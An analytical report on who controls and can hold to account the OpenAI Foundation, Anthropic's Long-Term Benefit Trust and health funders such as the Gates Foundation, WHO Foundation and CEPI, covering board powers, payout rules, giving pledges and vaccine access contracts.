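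The nonprofit has tried to use its full power once. In November 2023 its board, which then controlled the company directly, fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Nobody seriously disputed its right to fire him, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board.

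OpenAI's board explained its decision badly, and a better-prepared board might have won. But the episode also showed that most of OpenAI's value in 2023, unlike a chocolate maker's, lay in a few hundred people who could leave and in computers that belonged to Microsoft. The nonprofit's right to appoint directors gave it no control over either.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied these arrangements with Idan Reiter, doubts that the restructuring fixed the problem. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the current directors are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but a structure has to work with whoever is on the board in 20 years.

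### What Anthropic's trustees can order

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust no fortune to protect. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the company completed its share offering in November, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The trust's one special share carries no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts that majority at four of seven and reports that one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

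The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Two of the original five came from global health charities. Neil "Buddy" Shah, now the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell. Kanika Bahl, who has since left the trust, runs Evidence Action, known for its deworming and clean water programs. The other current trustees are Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; one seat is empty (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

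Shah's background should help the trust judge the quality of Anthropic's health programs. It also puts him in an awkward position, because the Clinton Health Access Initiative helped found the AI Commons for Global Health, whose buying guidance for governments could affect Anthropic's sales. Even without shares, a trustee can have reasons to be too lenient or too hard on the company. Shah could address this by staying out of work on the guidance and saying so publicly.

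The share-offering documents disclose many limits on the trust. One is that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence the company through the directors they pick and the advice they give. A trustee who wanted free access to Claude for every clinic in Malawi would have to find directors who agreed, and those directors would then have to persuade management.

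The seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary shareholder business, including the election of the other three directors. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some requirements for independent directors. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The trust must give that committee advance notice of new trustees, but the notice doesn't give the committee a veto.

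Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as meaning that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's lawyers presented the ability of a large stockholder majority to override the trustees as a safeguard for investors. AI Lab Watch, a project that scrutinizes AI developers' safety commitments, objected that this might leave the trust unable to do anything stockholders disliked. If Mowshowitz is right, power has since shifted from outside investors to insiders, which protects the trust from a hedge fund but not from the people it is meant to check.

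A vacancy can also end the trust's majority. The trust elected its fourth director in April 2026, and one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had gone through the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The trust therefore had a majority for a few weeks and then lacked one for at least four months, apparently because it was slow to find a replacement.

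Charitable money comes from elsewhere in Anthropic's structure. The company put about 847 million shares, around 5 percent of the total, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The fund's shares carry no general vote, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities. These charitable shareholders therefore have no say in general votes, whereas at Hershey and Novo Nordisk a charity with a minority of the shares outvotes everyone else.

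| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it elects | All | Four of seven |
| Financial stake in the company | About 26% at the restructuring | None |
| Who chooses its members | Its own board | The existing trustees |
| Members who also sit on the company's board | Nine of eleven | None |
| Power over safety | Can halt a release | Only through the directors it elects |
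| Public officials with an agreement to enforce | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None known |

### Who could enforce a charter

"Charter" can mean a statement of principles on a website or the certificate of incorporation that a company files with the state. A statement of principles has almost no legal force unless a contract or regulator gives it some, so it mattered that the attorneys general demanded that OpenAI keep its 2018 Charter in use. Courts do enforce certificates, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written a public benefit into theirs. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow those provisions even if someone unsympathetic to them gained control of the trust's special share.

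Beneficiaries have little legal power over a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must consider the people the company affects, but this requirement doesn't create a duty to those people. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance those people's interests with shareholders' interests, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

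A health charity could buy enough Anthropic shares to sue. It would need about 22,500, which would cost about $2 million at $88.91, the closing price on the company's first Friday of trading. For an unlisted company the threshold is 2 percent of the shares, which meant about $10 billion at OpenAI's valuation in the restructuring. The charity would probably lose anyway, because a court asks only whether the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could approve. Directors could pass that test whether they spent 1 percent of revenue on poor countries or 0.1 percent.

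Charity law requires a nonprofit to use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can take it to court if it doesn't. Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, tried to show that a donor could sue too. In his 2024 lawsuit, he accused Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission and enriching themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit conversion undone.

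The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May and dismissed the case (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors never got past the first question on their form (the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's founding promises ever bound it.

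Musk lost because he sued too late, which is a risk for anyone relying on a long-term pledge. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and changed its structure in stages, and he sued in 2024. A donor who waits to see whether a company will keep its word may miss the deadline to sue. Musk also had a rival AI company and a vast fortune to spend on lawyers, and few people with a grievance about a benefit pledge will have either.

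The attorneys general's agreement with OpenAI is probably the strongest legal protection any benefit pledge in AI has. The Hershey case shows that a state official can stop a charity's board from acting, but also that the official may be acting for local voters, who have little stake in clinics in Rwanda. The parties can also change the agreement. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

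### A charity and its main asset

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, argues that tying the charity to the company aligns commercial success with the mission, because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the nonprofit has to give. Wellcome and Novo Nordisk support his point about giving. Without the drug companies' profits, there would have been no Wellcome grants in the 1980s. A company can also do a lot of good through its ordinary business, and if cheaper AI is popular and profitable, nobody needs to order a company to provide it. But Taylor's argument gives the Foundation no reason to support anything that would lower the share price.

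Critics of nonprofit control think a charity will never act against a company that is its main asset. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's nonprofit and company are joined "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She prefers what California did in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies and their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards, such as the California Endowment. Those foundations were independent but had no say over the insurers. The same separation at OpenAI would end the nonprofit's right to halt an unsafe model.

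A nonprofit board can act against its main asset, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman while the company's value was soaring. All but one of the directors who fired him were outsiders with no shares in OpenAI. Fried and Reiter think boards like this one tend to damage their own cause, and their other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, which the board had tried to prevent.

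Fried concludes that such guardians work best when investors can remove them, because the guardians will then push the company only as far as investors will tolerate. In June 2026, before the offering gave the founders their majority, he preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's partly for this reason. His theory is plausible, but it is based on a handful of companies. If he is right, control can secure only decisions that cost investors fairly little. They would readily accept free credits for a thousand Rwandan clinics. They probably would not accept selling to every poor country at cost while paying customers wait for computing power. The Wellcome trustees faced roughly that kind of choice over AZT.

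The OpenAI Foundation could gradually sell much of its ordinary stake in OpenAI and still choose the board, because the right to appoint directors belongs to a separate class of shares. Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits, already wants it to diversify in case AI valuations fall. Diversifying would also leave the directors with less to lose when they consider halting a release or lowering a price. The Foundation would miss out on some gains if OpenAI kept growing, and large sales might push the share price down. Wellcome sold its company in three steps over nine years and still became one of the richest charities in the world.

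## Who can hold a giver to account

The OpenAI Foundation could raise cash by selling some of its OpenAI shares, but no law would make it give that cash away. Most large American foundations, by contrast, must give away a minimum amount each year. That is one of the few requirements anyone can enforce against them, and it gives the people they are trying to help no say.

The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane set out the three parts of accountability (standards, information and sanctions) in a 2005 article on abuses of power in world politics. They also asked whether power should be judged by the people who handed it over, as shareholders do when they elect a company's board, or by the people who have to live with the results. At a foundation the two groups barely overlap. Bill Gates, for example, supplied much of the Gates Foundation's money, while the people who live with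 the results of its work include children vaccinated in Niger.

### Trustees and tax law at the Gates Foundation

Until 2021 the Gates Foundation's only trustees were Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett, who had given the foundation tens of billions of dollars. Buffett resigned in 2021, the year the couple divorced, and the foundation then added outside trustees, including the Zimbabwean telecoms entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa. French Gates left in 2024 with $12.5 billion for her own charitable work. The outside trustees can argue with Gates, who chairs the board, but no health ministry or patients' group chose them.

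Buffett probably came closest to holding the foundation to account. In 2006 he promised it a yearly gift of shares on certain conditions, including that it spend the full value of each gift on top of 5 percent of its net assets. As a trustee, he could check whether it did, and he could withhold the money if it didn't. In 2024 he said that the gifts would stop at his death and that his children would direct the rest of his fortune.

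Outsiders can see fairly well where the foundation's money goes. The foundation publishes a searchable database of its grants, which Kennedy and Thakrar used to trace 640 grants to WHO, and its tax return lists its investments and what it pays its trustees. But outsiders can't see the terms of the grant contracts or the proposals the foundation turned down.

The standards in US law are mostly about money. Since 1969, Congress has required private foundations to distribute a minimum amount each year, now about 5 percent of their investment assets. A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay. If it falls short, it owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, and then 100 percent if it still does not distribute the money. Other rules ban deals with insiders. The Gates Foundation easily meets the 5 percent requirement, having paid out about $8 billion in 2024 from an endowment of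 about $77 billion. A foundation that spent the same share on a charitable program that achieved nothing would also meet it.

A host government can do more. In 2009 PATH, a Seattle nonprofit, used Gates Foundation money to start vaccinating more than 20,000 girls in two Indian states against HPV. Seven of the girls died, and the Indian government suspended the project in 2010. An inquiry found that the vaccine was unlikely to have caused the deaths, but that staff had been careless about consent. In many cases the warden of a girl's hostel had signed for her. India could stop the project because it controlled access to the girls and did not depend on the foundation's money. A poorer country would have found this harder. The suspension also did harm, since India went more than a decade without adding the vaccine to its national program.

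### Shares in Coca-Cola

Conflicts of interest are harder to police than payout. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) examined the Gates Foundation and four other large American foundations. In 2010 the trust that holds the Gates endowment owned about $620 million of McDonald's shares and $510 million of Coca-Cola's. Half of the trust's stock portfolio was in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which owned almost 9 percent of Coca-Cola. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation held $4.1 billion in the Kellogg cereal company, roughly half of its wealth.

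Sugary drinks contribute to diabetes and heart disease, which the Gates Foundation's grants to WHO have mostly not covered. That doesn't show that the endowment's shares in drinks companies affected the grants, and the foundation's interest in infectious disease is a simpler explanation. Stuckler and colleagues make the narrower point that foundations require employees to disclose their interests and step back from decisions, but those rules do not always cover the endowment or board appointments.

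Some conflicts of interest were specific. In early 2009, the Gates trust owned 3.7 million shares in Wyeth while the foundation and five governments were finalizing the subsidy for pneumococcal vaccines, one of which Wyeth made. The trust sold the shares that year, but Pfizer's takeover of Wyeth may explain the sale better than any worry about conflicts.

The issue has come up again with AI. In the autumn of 2025 the trust still held several billion dollars' worth of Microsoft shares, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. A few months later the foundation announced its partnership with OpenAI in Rwanda. A $50 million program is too small to move Microsoft's share price, so the trust had almost nothing to gain. Bill Gates's long attachment to Microsoft, which he co-founded, could matter more, and a register of shareholdings would not show it.

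### Twenty years' notice

In May 2025 Gates announced that the foundation would spend more than $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. It had previously planned to close 20 years after his death. The new plan averages $10 billion a year, a little above its $9 billion budget for 2026.

The Gates Foundation's planned closure limits how long one family's priorities can shape global health. But global health will also lose its largest private donor, and nobody outside the foundation has a right to be consulted on which funding ends first. WHO got more than half of its polio money from the foundation in 2022 and 2023, and Gavi has counted on it since 2000. Twenty years is generous notice if recipients know when their own funding will end. When the foundation handed over the Avahan HIV programs in India, the first to be transferred had only a few months to prepare and did badly.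 For each large program, the foundation could now publish the year it expects to stop paying and who has agreed to take over.

### WHO's rules and a way around them

WHO has its own defenses against donors. In 2016 the World Health Assembly adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which covers WHO's dealings with companies, charities, universities and foundations. WHO staff must find out who a prospective partner is, weigh the risks and list the partner in a public register. WHO may not deal with tobacco or arms companies. It may not take a company's money for a project if the company has a direct commercial interest in the outcome. It must treat a foundation as a company unless the foundation clearly makes its decisions independently of companies.

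In January 2017, WHO's Executive Board gave the Gates Foundation "official relations", the status that lets an organization speak at WHO's meetings but not vote. A group of health charities had objected, citing the endowment's investments in food and drink companies. The board had this information when it approved the foundation. That may have been the right decision, but the board would have found it hard to refuse a donor of that size.

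In 2020 WHO's leaders helped create a separate charity, the WHO Foundation, to raise money from companies and rich individuals that WHO cannot easily approach itself. WHO publishes every contribution it receives with the donor's name, but the WHO Foundation lets donors stay anonymous. Maani, Adrion and Collin examined the foundation's published donation lists in *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (2025).

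| Period | Total donations | Anonymous gifts over $100,000 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020–December 2021 | $28.2 million | $2.7 million | 9.6% |
| 2022 | $38.4 million | $24.2 million | 62.9% |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | $12.9 million | 79.8% |

(Elsewhere in the study the share for the first period is 16.8 percent, but the dollar totals work out to 9.6 percent.) The WHO Foundation fell from B to D on an A-to-E scale designed for rating the openness of think tanks.

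The last increase in the share of money from large anonymous donations depends on a single donor, who gave more than $11 million in 2023. Without that gift, the share would have been about a third that year, well below the 2022 level. But it is also a problem for the WHO Foundation to get most of a year's income from one unnamed person. The money was for the foundation's operating costs, which took just under $40 million of the $82.8 million it raised over the period. At the launch, Tedros had said the foundation would bring WHO more money free of conditions.

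The WHO Foundation's chief executive defended anonymous giving by saying that rich people who give publicly become targets for other fundraisers. That is true, and anonymity does little harm at a local hospital, but people need to know who is paying an organization that advises governments on sugar, alcohol and medicines. The foundation's gift policy excludes only tobacco and firearms makers, so alcohol and soft drink companies may give. Outsiders cannot check even those two exclusions without knowing the donors' names.

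The sums are tiny beside WHO's budget of $6.83 billion for 2024–2025, and Maani and colleagues ask whether they are worth the risk to WHO's reputation. There is no sign that any donor bought influence. But the WHO Foundation is legally separate from WHO, so the Assembly that wrote the 2016 rules has no vote on the foundation's gift policy. WHO could still refuse to let the foundation use its name until the foundation names all its large donors. Public anger can also work, as it did in 2018 when it led the Global Fund to drop a partnership with the brewer Heineken, but people could not have objected to a partnership kept secret from them.

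### Private power over public matters

Some philosophers object to large foundations even when the foundations disclose everything. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a foundation turns private wealth into power over public matters, and that taxpayers subsidize this through forgone tax revenue. Voters can't remove the trustees, and customers can't take their business elsewhere. A foundation can also last forever, so a donor's wishes may direct the money long after the donor has died.

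Yet Reich defends foundations, provided they do what elected governments and companies do badly. A foundation can spend 15 years on an idea that will probably fail. If the idea works, the foundation should bring the result to the public, and governments can then decide whether to adopt the idea.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, sets a stricter standard in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She argues that good results alone don't justify philanthropy, because it can put donors above the people they help. A donor who decides what is best for a district's clinics has made a decision that belonged to the people there, even if the donor decides well. This is a reason to prefer gifts with few conditions and to leave more choices to public bodies.

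A mother whose child survives meningitis may not care who chose the vaccine. Saunders-Hastings can accept that, because she claims that losing control over such choices is a real harm, but one the benefit may outweigh. Her view also explains why officials in poor countries sometimes resent programs that work.

Reich's defense of foundations as funders of experiments covers only part of what the Gates Foundation does. The meningitis vaccine fits, because the foundation paid for nine years of development and African governments then chose to use the result. Polio eradication took most of the foundation's grants to WHO, but governments had set that goal in 1988, so the money was a useful contribution to a public program rather than an experiment. The defense also leaves out the risk to participants. When an experiment fails, they may lose more than the foundation, which loses money it can spare.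 In India, hostel wardens signed the consent forms for some girls, who had not chosen to take part in an experiment.

Defenders of foundations can reply that governments are no better. Governments earmark far more of WHO's money than foundations do. Stuckler and colleagues, who criticize foundations, point out that many state aid agencies openly pursue their own country's interests and that state aid can also distort a poor country's health budget. Governments also withdraw, sometimes at shorter notice. The United States gave WHO a year's notice that it was leaving, while the Gates Foundation announced its closure 20 years ahead.

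Grant and Keohane distinguish two groups who might judge how power is used, the people who granted it and the people affected by it. American voters gave their government the power to give aid and can vote out a president who ends it. Patients in Malawi have no vote over an American president or a Gates Foundation trustee. If the people affected should be the judges, government aid is about as unaccountable as philanthropy. Foundations do worse only when the judges are the people who granted the power, because the founder granted it and usually still holds it.

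### How much the OpenAI Foundation gives

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to the tax return that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot quoted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year. OpenAI had reported $7.6 million in grants in 2024 on an earlier return.

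In March 2026 Taylor announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it toward an earlier promise of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience.

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Minimum planned for the year from March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| What a 5 percent rule would require | $8.35 billion | 5% |

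The 2025 figure is unfair to the OpenAI Foundation, which received its stake only in late October. A private foundation in its position would owe 5 percent only for the part of the year it held the shares, or about $1.5 billion, and would have until the end of 2026 to pay. By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. So it was behind the private-foundation schedule, but not unreasonably far behind for an organization that made its first full-time hires in March.

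The gap would grow quickly after that. The full $8.35 billion would be due by the end of 2027, and more if the shares kept rising. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September, 5 percent of which would be about $10 billion. The Gates Foundation planned to spend $9 billion in 2026 with less than half those assets. The OpenAI Foundation has set no timetable for its $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, spending it would take until about 2051, after the Gates Foundation has closed.

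### Why the 5 percent rule does not apply

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, a legal category that also covers hospitals, universities and food banks. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it has kept that status since the restructuring. The usual test is based on where a charity's support came from over five years and excludes gains on its shares, so a sharp rise in the share price does not by itself turn a public charity into a private foundation.

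A public charity has no minimum payout. Congress assumed organizations that depend on the public for money would have to keep the public happy. That assumption hardly fits the OpenAI Foundation, which holds $167 billion in shares. The foundation must still file a public tax return, spend its money on its charitable purpose and avoid enriching insiders.

Reclassifying the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation, as some critics want, would subject it to the payout rule but would probably force it to give up control of OpenAI, including its power over unsafe releases. American tax law discourages private foundations from controlling businesses and gives public charities more leeway, as Jones notes in *Enterprise Foundations*. A private foundation and its insiders together can usually hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares, while the OpenAI Foundation holds the shares that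 elect the whole board. Congress could instead write a payout rule for very large public charities that let them keep control of companies. The trustees could also adopt a payout rule themselves at any time.

California's attorney general has some of the power over OpenAI that Buffett once had over the Gates Foundation. Under the agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025, the attorney general can request a meeting with members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone, but it sets no minimum for grants.

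One clause that could matter a lot for sharing benefits requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, the Foundation could use this to get free model access for clinics in Rwanda beyond 2028. Not For Private Gain reports that the detailed agreement is not public and that little is known about what the company has supplied.

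That leaves outsiders with patchy information. The company has to publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission, but none had appeared by September 2026, and the deadline was the end of October. In July, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), by two leaders of the coalition that opposed the restructuring, reported that the attorney general's office had confirmed it was still investigating OpenAI. An investigation could lead to a sanction, but the office has not said what it is investigating.

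Outside groups that press the Foundation have had mixed experiences. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that PICO California, a member of the same coalition, received $450,000 and planned to keep pushing for larger grants. But OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized the company, demanding internal communications and looking for links to Elon Musk, who was suing it. A company facing a lawsuit is entitled to look for evidence, but a subpoena means legal bills and weeks of lost work for a small charity. Robert Ross, a member of OpenAI's advisory commission on philanthropy, called the demands "distressing".

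### Selling shares and spending faster

The Foundation has to sell shares to turn them into cash for grants. OpenAI is not yet on the stock market, so a seller has to find private buyers and usually needs the company's cooperation. If OpenAI lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner, large holders will probably have to wait some months before selling. Because the Foundation owns a quarter of the company, selling quickly will also push the price down.

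These obstacles don't rule out a 5 percent payout. To raise $8.35 billion, the Foundation would have to sell about 6 percent of its equity, or roughly 1.5 percent of the company. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to private investors in one sale. The Foundation would keep its control if it sold 1.5 percent of the company, as Aguilar and Bracy point out.

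*$1 billion is not enough* (Davidmanheim 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most forceful case for speed, arguing that the OpenAI Foundation should be spending tens of billions of dollars a year. It considers three possible futures. If OpenAI grows steadily, its shares will gain far more than 5 percent a year, and a foundation that gives away less than that is mainly accumulating wealth. If AI transforms the world within a few years, as OpenAI's leaders expect, charity will matter less afterwards, so the money does more good now. If AI turns out to be a bubble, the Foundation should sell its shares before it bursts.

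The case against waiting is weakest if OpenAI grows steadily, because there would then be more to give later. One reader, Michael Townsend, asked whether grantees would rather have $100 now or $10,000 in six years. Davidmanheim replied that giving away $20 billion a year would use up only about 13 percent of the eventual fortune. The real figure is still modest, at between 11 and 25 percent, depending on whether the gifts go out at the end or the start of each year. But Townsend's numbers would make OpenAI worth nearly $60 trillion, around twice what the US economy produces in a year. With more ordinary growth, waiting gains much less, and it doesn't help people who die in the meantime.

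Another reader, Tobias Häberli, objected that giving billions away well is hard. Coefficient Giving, an experienced funder, took until 2025 to direct more than $1 billion in a year. Häberli proposed a public target, such as 5 percent of assets by 2028. This seems the most sensible idea in the exchange, because it allows time to hire people and gives outsiders a date to check. Davidmanheim thinks the target is far too slow and says the Foundation could meanwhile give through organizations that already know how to do it well. GiveWell's best charities save a life for around $5,000. At that rate $1 billion would save about 200,000 people, though the cost per life rises as the cheapest opportunities run out.

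WHO is another possible recipient. In May 2026 its base budget was $420 million short, which is a quarter of 1 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. A gift without conditions would do more for WHO's independence than almost anything its members have agreed to, but WHO's rules might block it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so WHO would have trouble calling the Foundation clearly independent of OpenAI, which has an interest in what WHO recommends about AI in medicine. WHO could accept the money more easily if the Foundation had a separate board.

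The Foundation also has to avoid paying for things OpenAI would have bought anyway. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid for their places from company funds, according to Not For Private Gain. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid from its own funds, the Foundation's contribution was in effect a gift to the company. Counting such grants toward a payout target would make the target easier to meet and less useful.

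### Promises by Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, a day after Dario Amodei published an essay warning that extreme concentrations of wealth could "break society". At the time, Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth around $21 billion. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, based on the last private share price (Sataua, 2026). At the November IPO price it was worth $112 billion (Pollard, 2026), though its value could fall just as fast.

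Nobody can enforce the Anthropic founders' giving pledge. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share offering called the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. American courts do sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, typically when the charity has relied on it, for instance by starting a building. But the charity needs a definite promise, and no charity has one here. An attorney general can protect charitable money, but the founders still own the shares. Investors would also have little to complain about, since Anthropic warned them in the filing.

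Similar promises have a poor record. In 2010 Gates, French Gates and Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. By one count, only eight of the 22 original American signatories who had died by 2025 had kept that promise, though the number may rise because estates can take years to settle. The Anthropic founders have made a larger promise, and because they are much younger, they could have decades to keep it or change their minds.

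Anthropic employees have reasons not to hurry their giving. Money given in haste often goes to whoever asks first, and many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, Pollard reports. The company has gone further, since its Public Benefit Fund already holds shares. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

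If the employees give generously, many donors will be choosing causes, which would reduce the dependence on one funder that has troubled WHO. But it may be harder to trace grants to donors. Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a larger charity that makes grants on their advice. The charity reports the grants but doesn't have to say which donor recommended each one.

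Anthropic's founders could make their promise much easier to check by publishing a schedule of gifts, even before they choose recipients. Buffett's 2006 letter to the Gates Foundation fixed the number of shares he would give each year, so anyone could compare his gifts with the schedule. The founders could begin by moving some shares irrevocably into a charity with independent trustees. An attorney general would then have charitable assets to protect, even if the founders took years to decide what to fund.

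## Binding agreements to share benefits

A contract needs a second party and definite terms, and the Anthropic founders' giving pledge has neither. Global health has a long record of contracts meant to get vaccines and drugs to people who can't pay market prices. Foundations sign them with the researchers and companies they fund, WHO signs them with flu vaccine makers, and governments are now negotiating terms for the next pandemic.

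### Conditions attached to vaccine money

An access condition is a contract term requiring that a funded product be available and affordable to named groups. The Gates Foundation includes one when it funds new products, under its Global Access policy. Recipients must share what they learn and make the product available at an affordable price to the people who most need it in developing countries. If a grantee breaks the terms, the foundation can stop paying. In some of its investments in companies, it can also require the company to buy back the foundation's shares.

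Companies accept such terms most easily when they give up little. The Serum Institute agreed to sell MenAfriVac, a vaccine against group A meningitis, for under 50 cents a dose in return for the technology to make it. Almost nobody in rich countries needed the vaccine, so the company lost no better-paying customers by agreeing to the low price.

CEPI, the epidemic vaccine fund, had a harder time. Lawyers from WHO, Wellcome and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) helped write its original access policy, which set out what CEPI expected from its partners on prices and patents. CEPI was also to publish a summary of each contract unless its board approved an exception (Ravelo, 2019, *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens*).

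In December 2018 the board replaced this policy with a two-page statement of principles. CEPI said that the old requirements had "proved to be a barrier to many potential partners" and that contracts tailored to each partner would protect access better (quoted in Fletcher, *CEPI Board Reaffirms Commitment To Safeguard Access To New Vaccines*, 2019). MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) called the new policy "an alarming step backwards" and accused the board of giving in to industry. MSF's president had sat on the board until the autumn before the vote, and the charity complained that only seven voting members attended the December meeting. Gagandeep Kang, an Indian vaccine scientist who missed the vote, supported the new policy and told Ravelo that people should trust CEPI's managers to negotiate well.

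CEPI had a point, since an access rule is useless if no capable company will sign it. But the new policy no longer required CEPI to publish what each company had agreed to, so outsiders had to take much of it on trust. By March 2020 MSF was "cautiously optimistic" because CEPI had set up a board committee to review the access terms of every funding agreement.

COVID-19 then tested the contracts. In *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 28 of them, covering 17 partners, and found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and small, new companies. The review may be generous because CEPI supplied the documents and the interviewees were its own staff, but this finding is not flattering to CEPI.

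Public Citizen's *Covax's Choices* gives two examples. CureVac appears to have granted CEPI a "public health license", which in some circumstances would let CEPI require it to share its technology with other manufacturers. But CureVac withdrew its vaccine after it performed poorly in its main trial. Moderna's vaccine worked very well, and Public Citizen thought the company was violating CEPI's principle that vaccines should go where the need is greatest. CEPI had given Moderna only about $1 million, though. The US government committed billions and could have asked for far more on behalf of other countries, but by March 2021 it had contracts with several companies for more than a billion doses, all for Americans.

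### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

WHO has little money to offer a drug company, but its laboratory network has viruses that companies need. In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending the network samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and expected that Indonesians would not be able to afford the vaccine. After four years of talks, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

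Under the framework, countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine or drug manufacturer that wants a sample signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. The options include donating at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Disputes go to binding arbitration. Separately, the companies that use the network together owe WHO $28 million a year, set at half of what the network cost to run in 2010. WHO spends most of the money on laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries.

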